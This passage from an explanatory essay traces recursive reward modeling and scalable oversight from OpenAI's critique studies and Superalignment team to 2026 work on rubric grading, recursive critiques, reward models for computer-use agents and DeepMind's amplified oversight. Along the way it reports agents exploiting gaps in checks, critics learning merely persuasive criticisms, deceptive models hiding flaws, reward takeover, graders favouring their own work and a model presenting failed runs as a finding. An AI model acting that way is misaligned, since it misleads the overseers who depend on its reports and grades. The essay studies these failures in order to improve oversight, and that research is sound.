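These results made Leike more optimistic. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he called the 50% figure surprisingly strong, given that the task was easy and the model was no better at it than people. He took this to mean that helping people evaluate was easier than he had thought, though he acknowledged that the annotators might not have been very careful. He had also expected a larger gap between discrimination and critiquing. His team later looked for a clean example of the gap in simple tasks and in code but didn't find one. If models had a lot of knowledge that their critiques left out, he reasoned, examples should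 have been easier to find. But he found it worrying that the gap did not shrink in larger models.

This is good evidence that criticism can help people, but weaker evidence about models whose training rewards concealing flaws. The 2022 model had learned only by imitating people, and its training did not reward it for writing bad summaries that a judge would accept.

### The plan of August 2022

In August 2022, Leike and his colleagues John Schulman and Jeff Wu set out OpenAI's strategy in *Our approach to alignment research*. "Currently our main direction is based on RRM [recursive reward modeling]," they wrote. Their examples were the book summarizer, the critic, and a model that searched the web for quotations to help people check facts.

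The strategy began with ordinary reward modeling, which had recently worked well for language models. People preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with about 20,000 hours of human feedback, to those of an untuned model 100 times larger. OpenAI did not expect this to be enough for systems whose work people could no longer judge. The next step was to train assistants to help people judge such work, and the last was to train AI systems to do alignment research.

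Assistants would connect the last two steps by helping researchers judge a system's work, and those judgments would be used to train the system to do better research. As it improved, people would spend more time reviewing research and less doing their own, and the system's discoveries would help align its successor.

Leike considered this a more modest goal than aligning AI in general. A research system could work without internet access and could be worse than people at most other things. It would not have to compete with commercial products, so its developers could make it slower or less capable if that made it easier to supervise. But people would have to hand it nearly all the work. If they still had to do 1% themselves, at their usual speed, total output could rise at most a hundredfold.

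OpenAI listed several weaknesses in the plan, including that assistants could amplify their own subtle biases. Another was that the weakest system able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use, in which case AI would be of little help with the problem.

### The Superalignment team

The plan became a much larger project in July 2023, when OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist. The team's goal was to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) within four years. Its first milestone was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability.

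OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, not 20% of whatever it would have later. Leike told 80,000 Hours that the secured computing power included hardware on order, and that the company had set aside the 20% for the problem as a whole, not just his team.

AI-assisted evaluation would supply the training signal for the automated researcher. The team would then check the result with other methods, such as examining a model's inner workings. It also planned to deliberately train misaligned models and see whether its checks caught them. Leike wanted to keep these checks out of training, since a model trained to pass them might learn to do so without being aligned.

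By 2023, recursive reward modeling was one of several options. Leike listed it alongside debate and amplification in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a podcast interview with Filan that year. He still described the recursion, but OpenAI had not gone beyond the first critic. In an online exchange reproduced in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, Leike said that language models hadn't been good enough for much beyond writing critiques, and that his team had tried a little with GPT-4. He told Filan that GPT-4 was not very useful for alignment research either.

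### Criticisms of the plan

Filan raised a problem with the recursion. A critic, like any model trained on human approval, could learn to make criticisms that merely sound right. People who relied on it would then train the next critic to be even more persuasive, though each step would look like progress.

Leike agreed that this was one of the main things to find out. He proposed measuring it by planting subtle flaws in good work and seeing whether people with AI assistance found them, as in the 2022 study. AI systems could eventually plant the flaws. This method works only if the altered version is worse than the original, and Leike conceded to Filan that the method would not give researchers the truth in a strict sense. He was also skeptical of tests in which non-experts answer questions with an AI assistant and experts then check their answers. When his team had people who couldn't program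 look for problems in code this way, the participants did not know what to ask the assistant.

Mowshowitz doubted that alignment would survive being passed from one system to the next, comparing the process to a game of telephone. Each system would have to align one more capable than itself, so its mistakes would tend to carry over and grow. Leike hoped that alignment would instead improve with each system, since the automated researcher's most urgent job would be to make its successor more aligned than itself. The growing errors in the book summaries give Mowshowitz's worry some support, though summarizing a book is a very different task.

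Another objection was that a system able to do alignment research would already be dangerous. According to Mowshowitz, it would be a general intelligence and could speed up the development of more powerful AI. Leike told Filan that the system could be useful by doing small, well-defined tasks, such as suggesting a follow-up experiment to a paper, without pursuing long-term goals. Filan pointed out that choosing a good experiment requires knowing what the research is ultimately for. Leike thought the instructions could include this, and that a person could judge the suggestion immediately instead of waiting years to see whether it had helped.

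This would make the system safer only as long as people can recognize a good suggestion. Leike also wanted to measure dangerous abilities directly, such as a model's ability to copy itself off the company's computers, and compare them with the model's usefulness.

Leike answered concerns about speeding up AI development by arguing that companies would automate it anyway, and that alignment would benefit more from automation because far fewer people worked on alignment. Mowshowitz saw the first argument as a reason for pessimism, because a company that builds powerful AI first gets the benefits but bears only a small part of the harm if things go wrong, and so has too little incentive to spend its automated researchers' time on alignment.

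In the exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Paul Christiano criticized the idea of judging outcomes. Rewarding results lets an AI system use knowledge that people lack, but may eventually lead it to take control of the sensors or computers that produce its reward. Judging each proposed action in advance avoids some of this danger but gives up that knowledge. Christiano leaned further toward judging proposals than he thought Leike did. He considered neither problem serious yet but expected the danger of a takeover to become large. In a reply collected in *All of janleike's Comments + Replies*, Leike accepted that judging the process might reduce performance somewhat, which an automated researcher could tolerate, but noted that it might take much more of people's time.

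Some researchers think the hardest problem is that a model can learn the wrong goal even from a good training signal. Leike argued in 2022 that a trustworthy reward model would reveal the bad behavior when it appeared, and developers could then retrain the model. He acknowledged that they would also need to notice when circumstances had changed and prevent serious harm in the meantime. A model might change its own circumstances faster than people could update the reward model. His argument therefore depends on people recognizing the behavior in time, which a deceptive model would try to prevent.

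Leike made his largest concession about philosophy. He told Wei Dai that he was less optimistic about AI helping with philosophy than with technical research, because an AI system could write a persuasive manifesto that is very hard to refute. Dai worried most that the training might seem to work while bad arguments were fooling people. Dai added that even if the failure was obvious, AI might by then match people at everything except philosophy.

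### CriticGPT and the end of the team

The team's last major test of evaluation assistance used computer code instead of summaries. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, had contractors hide subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT, describe each bug, and rate several critiques of the altered code. They trained a reward model on the ratings and used it to train CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. CriticGPT caught far more of the hidden bugs than contractors who typically had five years of experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, people preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who started from its critiques made fewer such false reports than it did alone, and wrote more thorough reviews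 than contractors without help. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether critic-assisted labels train a better policy, because training models with and without the critic's help was too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models, but warned that this could be wrong if critics introduce consistent biases of their own. They described critique as only the first step of recursive reward modeling.

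The paper appeared in the summer of 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded the Superalignment team less than a year into its four-year plan. Sutskever and Leike had both left the company that May. Leike wrote on social media that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power and that OpenAI had put new products ahead of safety. Later that month he joined Anthropic to lead a new team working on scalable oversight and automated alignment research.

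## 2022–2026: from assisted people to automated graders

In OpenAI's critique studies, a model helped people judge another model's work. Over the same years, developers found ways to train models with far fewer human judgments. A model can compare answers under written principles, a program can check them, or a model can grade them against a rubric (a list of criteria). The 2018 design combined a learned reward, AI help with evaluation, and a user who judges at every level. The table shows how much of that design each newer method keeps.

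| Method | Source of the reward | AI's part in the evaluation | Where people use their judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive reward modeling | A reward model | Helps the user judge | At every level |
| AI preference labels | A reward model | Makes the comparisons | Writing the principles |
| Program-checked answers | A program | None | Choosing problems, writing reference answers and tests |
| Rubric grading | Scores on a list of criteria | Applies the criteria, and sometimes writes them | Writing or approving the criteria |

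Developers still train reward models on human preferences. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes the standard kind, which gives each complete answer a single score. This kind of model stays frozen while it scores, so it can improve only when developers retrain it. Others score each step, which gives the agent more to learn from, but they take more computation and are harder to train.

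### Preference labels from a model

Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022. In this method, a model reads a request, two possible answers and a written principle, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful answer. The probabilities it gives the two answers become a preference label, and a reward model learns from these labels much as it would from human labels.

Suppose someone asks how to get into a neighbor's Wi-Fi. One answer suggests asking the neighbor, and the other explains how to break in. If the model gives the first answer an 80% chance of being less harmful, the label is 0.8. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model matches this label when its score for the first answer is log 4, or about 1.4, higher than its score for the second.

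In the original version, people still compared answers for helpfulness, while the model compared them for harmlessness. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes the result as evidence that written principles can partially replace continuous human judgment.

A page of principles is much easier to read and argue about than thousands of labels, but people no longer see most of the cases where the model applies those principles. If the model takes "harmful" to include any mention of medicine doses, it will repeat that mistake in every relevant comparison, and the reward model will learn it.

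### Programs that check answers

For some tasks, developers don't need a learned reward. A program can compare the final answer to a math problem with a reference answer, or run code on a set of tests. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the answer or code passes and 0 if it fails.

Grading answers with a program is a return to the handwritten rewards that reward modeling was meant to replace. It works better here than in the boat race because a correct answer is much closer to what the user wants than a high score was. A program also costs little to run, and a confident tone doesn't affect its grades. People use their judgment before training starts, when they choose the problems and write the answers and tests, and nobody has to look at the agent's attempts.

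However, the program checks only what its author thought of. An agent can reach the right number through bad reasoning, or write code that handles only the test cases, and current agents do exploit such gaps. Many tasks also have no reference answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore treats learned reward models as a complement to rule-based rewards, useful where the agent needs more nuanced feedback.

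### Grading against a rubric

Rubrics extend automatic grading to work that a program can't check. A model scores the work on each criterion, and a formula combines the scores. If criterion j has weight w_j and the work gets a score c_j between 0 and 1, the total is

$$s = \sum_j w_j c_j$$

Grading with a rubric closely resembles the fantasy novel example from 2018, in which separate assistants reported on plot, grammar, characters and prose. But in that example the user read the reports and decided how much each one mattered, whereas a rubric fixes the weights in advance. Suppose a report on a drug trial gets 50% of its score for correct figures, 30% for citing sources and 20% for clear writing. A clear, well-cited report with invented figures would score 50%, although most readers would give it zero.

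A rubric also stops being useful for training once the agent meets every criterion, because all its answers then get the same score. Some developers therefore train a model to keep writing new rubrics. People then have even less influence over the grading, unless somebody checks the rubrics against human judgments.

Some reward models now write critiques too. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) contrasts the Bradley–Terry approach, which gives each answer a single score, with models that critique two answers before choosing between them. If developers reward such a model only for choosing correctly, it may choose correctly after writing a bad critique. They can instead reward the quality of the critique as well. The critique in the 2018 design helped a person reach a verdict, whereas these models give the verdict themselves, and a person may never read the critique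 or the verdict.

### Is a critique of a critique easier to judge?

None of these methods is recursive by itself. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested an idea close to the central one in the 2018 proposal: if judging an answer is easier than producing one, then judging a critique might be easier than writing one, and the same might hold for critiques of critiques, and so on.

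In one experiment, 32 university graduates worked on multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams. Two people answered each question and explained their reasoning. A critic read both explanations and gave an answer, which could differ from both. At the next level, another person read two such critiques along with the original answers and gave an answer.

Each level builds on more work than the last, so a fair comparison has to account for this. A critique of critiques involves the work of five people. Wen and colleagues compared it with two majority votes, one among answers and one among critiques, that each took about the same total effort. The last column shows the better of the two.

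| Test (64 questions each) | Answering | Critique | Critique of critiques | Best vote for the same effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

Accuracy rose at every level. The higher-level judgment was also easier in the sense that, in four of the five tests, people spent less time on a critique of critiques than on answering the question. For Chinese reading, they spent about 10 minutes instead of 18.

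But nearly all of the gain disappears in the fair comparison, which is with voting. One question is worth 1.6 percentage points, so the advantage was less than three questions in mathematics and about one or less in the other tests. Wen and colleagues added a third level in English and mathematics, which beat the best vote by 3.9 and 2.6 points respectively. These gains are encouraging, but each amounts to only two or three questions.

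The second experiment was closer to the situation that scalable oversight addresses. Two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and the larger Qwen2.5-72B, wrote the answers and critiques, and the questions were harder ones that the models answered better than the participants did. The table shows how often people were right.

| Questions and model | Answering alone | Judging the model's answers | Judging its critiques | Judging its critiques of critiques |
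|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, 7B | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, 72B | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

In 10 of the 12 cases with material from a model, people were right more often than the material they were judging, so they added something even on questions they could not answer well themselves. Most of the improvement came from seeing the model's answers. Critiques helped a little more in three of the four rows, but the third level made people less accurate in three of the four. Wen and colleagues report no equal-effort vote for this experiment, so some of the smaller gains might also have come from voting.

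Models did worse when they critiqued their own answers and critiques without people. Most of those tested barely improved on their first answers. On questions that Qwen2.5-14B found hard, it gave the right answer 55.5% of the time when it saw one right answer and one wrong one, but only 1.1% of the time when both were wrong. Higher levels of critique were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. These are small models from 2024, and current ones are much better at checking work, so the result is weak evidence of what models can do now.

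Wen and colleagues consider their method closer to debate than to recursive reward modeling, because it follows a chain of criticism instead of dividing the evaluation into parts. They didn't use the judgments to train a reward model or an agent. Their results modestly support the assumption that makes recursion attractive over two levels, but the support is mixed over three.

### Recursive agents that write their own rubrics

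In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained agents recursively. Their agent can hand part of a task to a copy of itself, which can hand on a smaller part, up to three levels deep. A program can check whether the whole task succeeded, but there is often no test for the subtasks because the agent invents them as it goes.

The agent therefore writes a rubric for each subtask before the copy starts work. Suppose it has to craft a tool in a game and asks a copy to make the handle. The rubric might give a weight of 0.7 to having the handle and 0.3 to leaving enough wood for the rest of the tool. The same model later grades the copy's work. If the copy made the handle but left only half the wood needed, it gets 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.85. If the copy never finished, it gets zero regardless of the other criteria, which avoids the problem with the invented drug-trial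 figures.

An agent that sets and marks its own exam could learn to write easy exams. Freezing the rubric in advance keeps the agent from fitting it to the finished work, but does not prevent it from writing a lenient one. Lyu and colleagues therefore train the rubric writing separately. They copy the state of the game at the moment of delegation, let the agent attempt the same subtask several times, and have an outside check mark each attempt as a success or failure. The rubric then has to score the successes higher. For every pair in which attempt i succeeded and attempt j failed, the penalty is

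$$\max(0,\ \delta - s_i + s_j)$$

where s is the rubric's score and δ is the margin it should leave between them. Take a margin of 0.2. If the success scores 0.7 and the failure 0.4, there is no penalty. If the failure scores 0.8, the penalty is 0.3. A lenient rubric that gives everything full marks is penalized by 0.2 on every pair, so leniency doesn't pay. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, there is nothing to compare and the program skips them.

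Of every 20 training updates, 16 train the agent to do tasks, using its own rubric scores for the subtasks and the program's verdict for the whole task. Two train rubric writing. The last two reward useful delegation. When a task succeeds, each delegated subtask gets credit equal to its share of the task's smallest pieces of work, so a subtask that covered four of eight such pieces would get 0.5.

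The researchers used a language model with 4 billion parameters and two text-based games. In the crafting game, TextCraft-Synth, a program can also check each subtask. In TextWorld-Sync, where several agents have to coordinate, another language model checked the subtasks. The comparison method marks each subtask as pass or fail based on the outside check.

| Reward for subtasks | TextCraft-Synth | TextWorld-Sync |
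|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail from the outside check | 68.9% | 51.9% |
| Own rubrics, without training in writing them | 72.3% | 51.1% |
| Own rubrics, with training in writing them | 74.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, plus a reward for useful delegation | 74.3% | 65.1% |

In TextWorld-Sync, rubrics trained against checked outcomes did better than pass-or-fail labels, while untrained rubrics did not. The full method also needed about a quarter as many calls to the outside judge. Outcomes mattered in another test too, where success in the crafting game fell by 9 points when the researchers added a reward for rubrics that spread out the scores, whether or not the better attempts scored higher.

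Lyu and colleagues conclude that learning to judge work makes the agent better at doing it, because one network does both. The evidence is mixed. When they trained the agent to write rubrics while keeping the pass-or-fail rewards, it improved in the crafting game but fell to 45.6% in TextWorld-Sync. It seems safer to say that trained rubrics make better rewards.

This is recursion with a learned evaluation at each level, and outside checks on subtasks make it harder for errors to build up from one level to the next. Unlike the 2018 proposal, it divides up the task as well as the evaluation, and no user judges anything during training. It also relies on a program that can check whether the final result is right, while recursive reward modeling was meant for tasks where nobody can easily tell. Lyu and colleagues leave such tasks to future work.

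### Reward models for agents that use a computer

Other researchers have returned to an aim of the 2018 proposal, building agents that use a mouse and keyboard as people do. Developers often test such agents with a separate script for each task, which might check whether a file was renamed correctly. Someone has to write each script, so a learned reward is attractive again.

In *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model that takes an instruction and a screen recording and predicts whether the agent carried out the instruction. The model doesn't receive the agent's reasoning, so it can evaluate any agent, and the agent can't use that reasoning to influence the prediction.

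The judgments in the 53,000 training examples come from several sources. About 23,000 examples are recordings of 30 agents on 361 tasks, and scripts marked each recording as a success or failure. Most of the others began as successful demonstrations, so the researchers created failures by having a language model write plausible but wrong instructions for recordings. For example, a recording of someone making a heading bold might be paired with "make the heading italic". People then checked these pairs and kept the good ones.

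Most of the screen stays the same from one step to the next, and the deciding detail may be a single word in a small box. The model therefore drops large uniform areas and anything that has not changed, which lets it process long recordings at high resolution.

On 789 recordings held back from training, the larger version was right 84.7% of the time, while the best general-purpose model, Seed-2.0 Pro, was right 80.3% of the time and GPT-5.2 75.0%. But on recordings of actual agents, it scored 82.5%, the same as GPT-5.2 and slightly below Seed-2.0 Pro. Its lead came from the other recordings, in which the researchers had created failures by the same method they used for its training data.

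For training agents, the recordings that matter are those of agents. About one in seven of the agent runs that the model approved had failed. Song and colleagues did not train an agent on the model's verdicts, so nobody knows whether an agent would learn to produce more failures that the model approves. The Hero reward model also looked accurate until a new agent was trained on it.

The need for help with this kind of evaluation is growing because agents' runs now take longer to watch. An Atari clip took a few seconds. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Watching a thousand such runs at normal speed would take a person more than 660 hours.

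### Can models grade work fairly?

A model may favor its own work when grading. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* measured this on news summaries with GPT-4-era models. If a model gave another model's summary 2 points out of 5 and its own summary of the same article 3, the other summary got a relative score of 2/(2 + 3), or 0.4. A score below 0.5 means the grader preferred its own summary, which could be fair if that summary was better.

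Recent evidence on harder work comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tests models on its own staff's tasks. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a first round in October with six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees.

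One of the failures shows how hard such work can be to grade. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models. A grader who read only the write-up and scored it on whether the result was clear and surprising might well have given it a good mark.

In the November round, no model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also reports that models preferred their own output to human work that people had judged better. That judgment makes the result more troubling than the finding about summaries. Human grading also put 17 points between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

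The trade publication R&D World describes a similar problem with AI agents that wrote research papers and reviewed their own drafts. Over ten rounds of revision on one paper, the agent mostly rated its work a "weak reject" and never recommended acceptance, but human experts rejected the work outright. When several review tools gave different results, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one.

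A grader that overrates its own writing does more damage to a reward model than one that is equally lenient with every answer. Adding a point to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, but adding points only to the grader's own drafts can reverse it. If a human draft deserves a 7 and the grader's draft a 6, two extra points get the grader's draft labeled as the better one. An agent trained on such labels would learn to write more like its grader, even though the human wrote better.

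Checks against known outcomes, like those in the rubric experiment, can catch this bias where such outcomes exist. When the output is a research article, someone has to read it. Epoch's October results suggest that this work will not end soon, since Hong and colleagues note that people still had to evaluate the output and fix each mistake.

### Amplified oversight at Google DeepMind

DeepMind, where recursive reward modeling began, still works on helping people judge AI systems, which its safety team calls amplified oversight. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes the aim as letting "weak overseers" give good incentives during training to strong AI systems, ideally including those that surpass people.

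The team now puts most of its effort in this area into experiments with debate, which it has not yet published, but it has published a theoretical answer to the obfuscated arguments problem. In the new version of debate, the opponent estimates how likely each step is to be true instead of having to find the hidden flaw. The dishonest debater then has to say which estimate is unreasonable, but it can't, because its own argument has made the flaw too hard to locate.

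The team also studied people who check facts in a model's answers with AI help, a task close to the one evaluation assistants were meant to support. Showing people evidence that an AI system had found helped a lot, but adding the system's reasoning and confidence could make them trust it too much and reduce their overall accuracy. The best assistant for this task may therefore be one that finds the relevant passage and leaves the verdict to the person.

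A third line of work, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, resembles the approval feedback that DeepMind had tested in REALab. The agent learns only from an overseer's opinion of each step. Suppose a coding agent could weaken a test now and collect a higher reward an hour later. With this training, it gains nothing from the plan unless the overseer approves of weakening the test, so the overseer doesn't have to detect the whole plan. However, the agent also has no incentive to pursue good plans whose benefits the overseer can't foresee.

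Shah and Farquhar do not mention recursive reward modeling. Overman and Bayati mention it, alongside iterated amplification, as an earlier proposal. No AI laboratory seems to have said in 2026 that it uses recursive reward modeling, but laboratories publish only part of their work, and some may use something similar under another name.
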